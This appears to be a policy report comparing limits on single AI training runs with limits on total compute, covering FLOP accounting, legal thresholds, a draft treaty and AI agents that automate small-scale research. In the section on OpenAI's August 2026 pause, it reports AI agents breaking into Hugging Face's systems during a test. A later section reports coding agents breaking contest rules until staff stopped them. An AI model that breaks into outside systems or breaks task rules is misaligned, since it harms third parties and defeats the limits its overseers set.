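# Limiting single AI training runs or limiting total compute: which better restrains AI-driven algorithmic progress

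## Runs, chips and the two kinds of limit

Compute limits are proposed rules that would slow or contain AI development by restricting the computing power ("compute") it uses. The two most discussed kinds are per-run limits and aggregate limits. A per-run limit forbids any single training run above a stated size, or allows it only with official approval. An aggregate limit restricts the total chips, or the total computation over a period, that one company, laboratory or state controls. Either would hold back the largest AI models. But much AI progress also comes from better methods, which researchers find through experiments that are often far smaller than the training runs behind well-known models. The two kinds of limit affect this research differently.

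Supporters of such rules focus on compute because it is physical and countable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so running many of them together requires a large building and power supply.

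### Training, experiments and serving

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the process that sets those numbers. For a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this step an enormous number of times, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. Developers usually begin with a long stage on a broad range of text (pre-training), then add shorter stages that shape how the model answers and reasons (post-training). The result is a file of parameters that they can copy and use.

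Researchers also train models as experiments, to test new methods. For example, a researcher might train two small models, one with a proposed improvement and one without, compare them, and have no further use for either. Some experiments are rehearsals for a planned large run. Epoch AI notes that companies often call these "derisking runs". Serving a model, or inference, means applying the finished parameters to users' requests without changing them.

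People commonly use a model's "training compute" to mean only the operations that produced its final version, a convention that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes. That leaves out most spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. The shares also measure money rather than arithmetic.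 Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does, so their share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending.

Training, experiments and serving all consist mainly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, so the same chips can do all three. NVIDIA sells its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, for both training and running models. A developer can therefore divide one fleet of chips among the three uses and shift much of it between them as its needs change. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between R&D and serving in 2025, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024.

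### Measuring work and measuring speed

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. For the most common kind of language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. The first model above that size in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolates that there will be around 30 by the start of 2027.

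FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or group of chips, while FLOP counts the operations in a finished or planned piece of work. The units differ as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres, but their similar abbreviations make them easy to confuse.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second (roughly 10^15 FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. (NVIDIA's product page lists values twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip certain zero entries.) A plain FLOP count does not adjust for precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time, and the run's official size grows accordingly.

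Fleets contain many types of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the peak speed of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 8-bit speeds for the conversion, which makes one Amazon Trainium2 chip equal to about 0.66 of an H100 and one Nvidia GB200 equal to about 2.5. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, but serving a model also depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. In one comparison in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

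The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in effect defines TPP as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The measure excludes the gain from skipping zeros. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16-bit precision (989 × 16) and 8-bit precision (1,979 × 8), so TPP largely cancels out the effect of precision. The bureau set its main threshold for a single chip at 4,800. Its *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) also applied TPP to hardware in bulk, allowing exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient, the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s. That rule limited how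 much a recipient could import under the exception each year, but not how much it could hold in total.

### From chips to computation

One formula connects the hardware to the work:

computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short because they wait for data from memory or from one another. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues proposed the formula to estimate the training compute of models whose developers had not published it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies it to ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developers reported about 2,500 days of work by a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds a day, a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

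The example developer is an invented company that can use 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, its fleet performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day and 1.3 × 10^27 a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on the whole fleet would take 29 days.

The company's fleet is modest by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, when the smallest of the five leading developers Epoch tracks had 615,000. The 40% utilization is the middle of the range Epoch AI reports as typical for large training runs, 30–50%. It is high for an entire fleet over a year, since experiments and serving usually use each chip less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assumed only 15–35% even for the pre-training of the models they studied. The yearly figure is best read as what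 the fleet could do if its owner ran it well.

A per-run limit caps how much of the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP may go into any one model, but not the number of runs. An aggregate limit caps the total, including experiments and serving. It also indirectly limits the largest run, since no run can use more than the total.

### Three rules called a compute cap

People use "compute cap" to mean a limit on the size of each run, a limit on the hardware an actor holds, or a budget of operations over a period. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes hardware caps from budgets. His examples are a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which would permit five H100s, and a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, which is roughly the output of a single H100 at 40% utilisation. The table applies each rule to the example developer, with the hardware limit and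 the budget set to allow the same yearly total.

| Rule | What it restricts | What the example developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run limit of 10^26 FLOP | The computation in any one training run | Use all its chips all year, for 12 runs at the limit or more than 1,200 runs of 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents | The chips it holds at any moment | Perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year; a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 58 days |
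| Budget of 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year | The sum of its operations in the year | Keep all its chips but use them for only half the year; a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days |

The hardware limit and the budget permit the same total computation at 40% utilisation, but they reward different behaviour. Under a hardware limit, a company whose engineers raise utilisation from 40% to 50% gets a quarter more computation. Under a budget, the same improvement only makes the work finish sooner, and idle chips use none of the allowance. Some research also needs many chips but little computation. Barnett estimates that the development of ZeRO, a technique for spreading the memory demands of training across many chips, used hardware with a combined speed of about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. A tight hardware limit could have stopped that project, whereas a tight budget would have allowed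 it.

Even careful work can confuse the two kinds of limit. A chart in Barnett's paper plots the computation used for each of a set of research advances, summed over all the models trained for it. In the text, the cap on this total is a budget, but the caption describes regulators limiting "training runs" to a given size. The two readings can give opposite results. A project of ten runs at 10^20 FLOP each totals 10^21 FLOP, so it would exceed a budget of 5 × 10^20 FLOP but comply with a per-run limit of the same size.

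A cap of any of these kinds also differs from a reporting trigger, a threshold above which training remains lawful but developers take on extra duties. They might have to notify an authority, accept monitoring or test the model for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI notes that several governments already attach requirements to models above a stated amount of training compute. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the example developer plans a run twice that size, a cap would require it to shrink the run or get approval, while a trigger would let it proceed after filing the paperwork and doing the tests. The trigger doesn't itself limit anyone's compute, though the expense may deter some developers and the filings give the authority a record of who is training what.

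### Why better algorithms complicate a limit

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a fixed limit would permit steadily more capable systems. The rate might not stay at three. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems could do all of the research themselves. Better systems would find better methods, which would yield still better systems. If this loop kept accelerating progress without additional hardware, it would produce what they call a software intelligence explosion. However, discoveries tend to become harder once researchers have made the easy ones,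 and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is plausible and suggest that it could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months. They also examine two obstacles, which are that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once and that training each new generation of models takes time. An aggregate limit would directly restrict the number of experiments, while a per-run limit would restrict only the size of each new generation.

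## Limits on the size of a single training run

A per-run limit requires an estimate of how large a training run will be, preferably before it starts, and a rule for what happens if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The European Union, California and New York have each written such a threshold into law, but all three thresholds trigger reporting requirements and none forbids a run. Outright caps have so far only been proposed. The EU has published detailed instructions for estimating a run's size, and a cap would need similar ones.

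### Estimating the size of a run

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and developers estimate for themselves whether a model will exceed it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should make this estimate before the large pre-training run begins. It already knows roughly how much computation it will use, because it has to plan the run and set aside the chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking its computation for as long as it develops the model, because later fine-tuning could push the total over the threshold.

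The company may calculate training compute from its hardware use or from the model's parameters and training tokens. For one language model, the Commission took the developer's published figure of 370,000 hours of H100 time, assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The total includes compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and most privately generated training data, though it is hard to decide what counts as one run.

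Experiments mostly do not count toward the total. The European Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. A company could therefore use 10^27 FLOP to find better methods without bringing any model closer to the threshold. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers experiments from which only an AI system draws lessons.

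The EU guidelines allow an estimate to be wrong by up to 30% of the reported figure, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might really have used 1.17 × 10^25. This error matters little when exceeding 10^25 FLOP only requires a notification. If exceeding it were banned, the same error would mean that a run reported as legal was illegal, and a careful company would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to be sure of complying. A regulator enforcing a cap would need either more accurate measurements than the EU now requires or a wide safety margin.

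### Thresholds in law

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model above the 10^25 line has "high impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models, and therefore classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, in the same edition, the company may send arguments with its notification that the model is an exception, but it must carry out its duties while the Commission considers those arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as having systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact warrant it.

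*Article 55* (RGPD's copy) requires the company to evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The company must also assess and reduce risks across the Union, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to comply. None of these articles sets a size above which training is illegal. A company planning a run a hundred times larger than the threshold would have the same duties as one that had just crossed it.

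California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model they release. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

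New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. As in California, a developer may train a model of any size if it meets these duties.

Political pressure can also push a threshold up, as the EU's experience shows. Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI regulation for the news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted the 10^25 threshold raised to spare local companies the burden, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio favoured a revision. His *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the European Commission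 had not committed to changing it. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Raising it makes sense for a law meant to single out the few most advanced models of the day, but a cap meant to hold capabilities down would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

### A draft treaty with a ban

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a true cap. States would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military use. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would declare their large concentrations of advanced chips and rehearse emergency plans, including stopping a run just before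 or just after it crossed the threshold. They would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. A new international agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

The training-compute thresholds in current law and the draft treaty span five orders of magnitude. The table shows the hardware equivalent of each, assuming 40% utilisation.

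| Line | Effect above it | Whole fleet of the example developer | H100s needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti's draft: safety rules | 25 seconds | About 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, which brings documentation duties | 42 minutes | About 100 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Miotti's draft: ban | 7 hours | About 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: systemic-risk duties | 3 days | About 10,000 |
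| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York: frontier-model duties | 29 days | About 100,000 |

Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would leave most of the computation uncounted. The Commission's rule avoids this problem by counting every operation equally.

Miotti's argument for a ban begins with the industry's own warnings. Leaders of AI companies had publicly estimated the risk of catastrophe at levels few people would accept from another technology, yet the companies kept building larger systems. Ian Hogarth, who then led the British government's AI taskforce, had observed that AI capabilities were advancing far faster than safety research. Miotti concluded that competing companies would not stop on their own and that governments would have to act together to stop them.

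Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that testing a finished system comes too late if it can acquire dangerous abilities during training. They therefore wanted training runs supervised from the start, with the power to abort them. Under their plan, only a single international laboratory could train above a compute limit. They too suggested 10^24 FLOP, based on the compute that leading models used at the time. Their argument is about the next generation of models, so it supports stopping somewhere near the current frontier, but it does not show that models become dangerous at 10^24 FLOP.

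### Few developers, and only new models

Supporters also argue that per-run limits are not very intrusive. The limits apply to new models trained with more computation than any before them, which are the models whose abilities people know least about. Few organisations can attempt such a training run. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model. They propose that governments require cloud companies to refuse runs above the limit, so that ordinary customers would not have to deal with the rules themselves.

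A limit on new training also does not restrict existing services. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the example developer could keep selling access to all its existing models, and could use all its chips to do so. An aggregate limit might force it to choose between serving customers and doing research. But this advantage depends on how the limit is drafted. Miotti's text prohibits possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them. With tens of models at or near 10^25 FLOP, a treaty with that wording would now require companies to withdraw widely used products, unless the parties agreed to an exception. A later draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, combines limits on training runs with controls on chips.

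Keeping the number of affected actors small is harder. Suppose governments had adopted the 10^24 FLOP limit in 2023 and wanted to hold capabilities at the level it then allowed. At the threefold annual improvement that Barnett cites, they would have had to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP by 2026. A developer would have needed about 1,000 H100s to reach the original limit in a month, but fewer than 40 to reach the lower one. Many universities and small companies could assemble that much hardware. If governments instead left the limit unchanged, it would still affect few developers, but only because developers could build more capable models without reaching it.

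### When the largest run does not produce the best model

The case for per-run limits assumes that larger runs produce more capable models. OpenAI's 2025 releases complicated that assumption. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5, released in August, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it performed better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the previous whole-numbered version. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend. A cap set between the amounts of compute the two models actually used would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed its more capable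 successor.

Epoch attributes the result to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and these made additional post-training far more productive. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from one test to another. If it is about right, one family of techniques produced a gain that would take two years at Barnett's rate.

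Defenders can reply that the saving was a one-off, since post-training could grow quickly because it started so small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling up post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, $2 million becomes $20 million after four months, matching the pre-training in the example, and $200 million after eight. Post-training then accounts for most of the spending, so another tenfold increase requires nearly ten times as much computation for the whole run. Epoch therefore expected the shift towards post-training to end within about a year, after which total training compute would start growing again. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

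The prediction appears to have held. OpenAI said that it built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 chips (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). This is the company's own description, and a chip count does not give the run's size in FLOP, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI no longer needed large runs.

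Epoch's explanation of why OpenAI kept GPT-5 small also supports the defenders of a cap on single runs. Epoch says that post-training a larger model would have required more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage while rivals were gaining on it. It does not suggest that a larger model with the same kind of post-training would have been no better. A cap would have ruled out that larger model too, and so would still have held back the best system OpenAI could build. For this to work, the regulator must count post-training towards the limit, as the EU and California already do towards their thresholds. A cap on pre-training alone would have restrained developers less and less as they moved computation into post-training.

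The reply is weaker on algorithmic progress. A cap restricts what a developer can do with a new technique, but it would not have prevented researchers from finding this one. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that gains in efficiency could undermine a limit based on compute, and proposed lowering the threshold over time. Regulators would then be reacting to methods researchers had already discovered, and would have to notice each one and estimate its effect to know how far to lower the threshold.

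### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI briefly imposed something like a per-run limit on itself. During a cybersecurity test in July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The company's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller-scale training and tests went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other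 research and product work also continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This gives some support to per-run limits, because a leading developer identified the run that worried it most and paused it without shutting down the rest of the laboratory. But OpenAI set its own conditions for the restart and decided when it had met them, and it published no FLOP threshold. Size was only one of its criteria, alongside a model's abilities and its access to tools and the internet, and some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after the large one resumed.

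The delays to research came largely from the other restrictions. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work job by job before letting it resume. OpenAI said the new standards were a great burden to meet and had delayed frontier research. The standards also applied to small jobs, which a limit on the size of a run would not have affected.

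## How algorithmic research proceeds in many small runs

Muon, a training method that developers now use in some very large language models, began in a public contest to train a tiny one. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's measured errors into adjustments to its parameters. The parameters in each layer form large grids of numbers, and an ordinary optimiser tends to adjust each grid mainly in a few directions. Muon evens out the adjustment so that every direction counts about equally, which requires some extra multiplication at each step.

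The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest created by the researcher Keller Jordan. Entrants train a model of 124 million parameters on eight H100s until its error on a fixed sample of web text falls to a set level, and the shortest time wins. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed the contest's public history and found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The third record used a training method called Muon. Even a 45-minute run at 40% utilisation takes less than 10^19 FLOP, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run would have allowed Muon's inventors about 100,000 times the compute of such a run. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai later used Muon in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which METR describes as frontier-scale models.

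### From a five-minute trial to a larger model

Researchers usually test a method at several model sizes before using it in a huge model, and drop it if it stops helping. Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding employee of OpenAI, describes his routine in *nanochat*, a small public program for training chat models. He changes something in the code, trains a 12-layer model for about five minutes on eight H100s, and checks whether the error fell. He accepts a change only if it also works at other depths. In the main test, a model of 24 to 26 layers has to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a score that combines 22 benchmarks. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the first run to pass took 3.04 hours and 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, equivalent to about 36 of the five-minute trials.

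A company preparing a run of 10^25 FLOP would then move to larger tests. It might compare models with and without the new method at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The eight runs would take about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or about 2% of the final run. Most ideas fail early, so the company would run the larger comparisons only for the few that survive the smaller ones.

The 31-fold speedup in the speedrun overstates what such contests contribute to frontier models. METR's author, who classified the records with the help of an AI coding tool, attributed a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest, which multiply to about 31. Much of the gain came from catching up with methods that researchers elsewhere already had. Some records also save time only by keeping the chips busier,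 without reducing the arithmetic, so they would not help a developer train a better model under a limit on FLOP. METR cites two estimates that FLOP efficiency has improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since GPT-2, well below the factor of three that Barnett cites.

The list of records also leaves out the entrants' failures. METR points out that nobody knows how many ideas people tried and abandoned between records, so the 77 records must have taken far more than 77 experiments.

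### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers can judge a method from small runs because a model's error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, commonly of the form

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that they fit to the results of small runs. The part of the error above the floor shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose that it is 1.00 at 10^20 FLOP, 0.80 at 10^21 and 0.64 at 10^22. Each step multiplies it by 0.8, so two more steps give a prediction of 0.41 at 10^24. The three small runs together use about 1% of the compute of the run they predict.

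To compare two methods, researchers fit a curve of error against compute for each. If the old method needs twice as much compute as the new one to reach the same error, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. If the gain is 2 at every size they test, they have some reason to expect a similar gain at larger sizes.

A large run also needs the right settings, such as how much text the model processes between adjustments (the batch size) and how large each adjustment is (the learning rate). The best values change with model size. Searching for them on the large model would take many large runs, so developers find them on small models and use rules to convert them for the large one. In nanochat, the user chooses only the number of layers, and the program calculates the model's width, learning rate, length of training and other settings from that number.

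The conversion failed for Karpathy in one case. He had tuned a batch size of about half a million tokens on 12-layer models and used it unchanged at 26 layers, but later experiments showed that the deeper model did better with a million. Doubling the batch size and slightly shortening the training cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. He then added a rule that calculates the batch size from the depth. A test at the smaller size could not have revealed the mistake, but one of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP was enough, which is less than 1/20,000 of a 10^24 FLOP limit.

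Small tests can also mislead researchers about a method. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes and found that some techniques helped at both, with a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. Other techniques made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew, so a researcher who tested only the smaller size would have discarded them.

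Predictions also become less accurate the further they extend beyond the measurements. If the true factor per step in the example above were 0.81 instead of 0.80, the developer would need about twice the planned compute to reach the error predicted for five steps beyond the last measurement. Epoch AI raised this concern about a study of algorithmic progress that used runs of 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP to estimate gains at 10^23. The curve may have a different shape at sizes the study didn't test.

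Random variation between runs can hide small improvements. Karpathy once trained the same model seven times with the same command. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven runs missed the pass mark of about 0.257. To detect an improvement of one or two per cent amid that noise, researchers have to run both the old and new versions several times. A per-run limit allows as many repeats as the chips can handle, while an aggregate limit counts every repeat towards the total.

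### How much compute goes to experiments

Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, according to the estimate given earlier. Epoch AI based the $5 billion total on press reports of figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. These included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Without the doubling, the final runs' share would be 12.5% instead of 10%. OpenAI's figures also relied on projections for the last three months of the year.

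OpenAI did not publish the cost of its final runs either. Epoch estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's run by multiplying plausible ranges for the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The low ends give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the R&D total.

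The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are more certain because the companies disclosed them, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the models' training compute, an assumed utilisation and a rental price. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to a single video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimated cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowered MiniMax's final-run share from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the shares of the other two companies.

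The remaining 80–90% includes models that the companies trained and never released. Some of those runs may have been large enough to exceed a per-run limit, so the whole share can't be counted as spending on small experiments. The estimates don't show how much of the spending goes to runs below 10^24 FLOP, or below any other size.

Newer figures are less detailed. In September 2026 Epoch AI was still citing its 2024 estimate for OpenAI, although OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic disclosed its spending when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. By the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, five times as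 much as a year earlier. That figure isn't split between experiments and final runs. But Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that it could respond to a per-run limit by using chips meant for a large run on experiments instead.

### AI agents that run the experiments

A researcher can write, start and check only a limited number of experiments in a day. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent does this work. The agent edits the code that trains a small model, trains the model for five minutes and measures the error. It keeps the change if the error fell and discards it otherwise, then starts again.

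*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. According to the website Garry's List, Karpathy's larger version of the project ran on eight H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP in two days, so the entire search would have used less than a thousandth of the compute of a single 10^24 FLOP training run.

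The improvement held when Karpathy moved to a larger model. The agent had developed its changes on a 12-layer model, and on a 24-layer model they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. He trained the improved model five times, and the average score was comfortably above the pass mark. This is good evidence that the changes transfer to a modestly larger model, but both models are tiny by commercial standards. The agent also had only 630 lines of code to search, far fewer than frontier developers have. Karpathy still expects frontier developers to use the same approach, with many agents tuning small models and people or agents who "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

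Some critics replied that Google, Microsoft and others had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Those systems mostly try random variations or combine the most successful earlier ones, within a range that people set. Karpathy answered that his agent can write any code, learn from its past experiments and search the internet. Kahn also describes a trial by Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, whose agent ran 37 experiments overnight on a model for internal company data. Lütke reported a 19% gain, but no one has independently checked that figure.

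A much larger search produced a smaller gain. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, about two weeks on a version of the speedrun in which entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The winner is whoever reaches the target error in the fewest training steps. The agents completed about 10,000 runs in 14,000 hours of H200 time (the H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100). The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. Prime Intellect reported no test on larger models.

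At 40% utilisation, the whole search took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of what a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow for a single run. The average run took about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. A regulator who looked only at the size of single runs would have had no reason to notice this work.

The agents still depended on people. Staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also to stop rule-breaking or redirect an agent that had fixated on one method. Claude Code often stopped and waited for instructions despite being told to continue. Both agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but when Prime Intellect required new ideas from them, none beat the baseline. Some of these failures may have come from poor testing, because the agents sometimes judged a new optimiser without tuning its learning rate, and Codex ended some runs early.

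METR found a similar pattern in the main speedrun. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate advances. One of the agents noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Most of the recent human records were no deeper, so these four cases can't show that agents are worse at finding original ideas. The teams also didn't say how much compute the agents used or how closely people guided them.

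Modest ideas can together produce large gains. Shallow and moderate changes produced a factor of about 21 out of the speedrun's overall factor of 31. If agents can find many such changes cheaply, the supply of chips will restrict research more and the supply of researchers less.

### How many runs a limit permits

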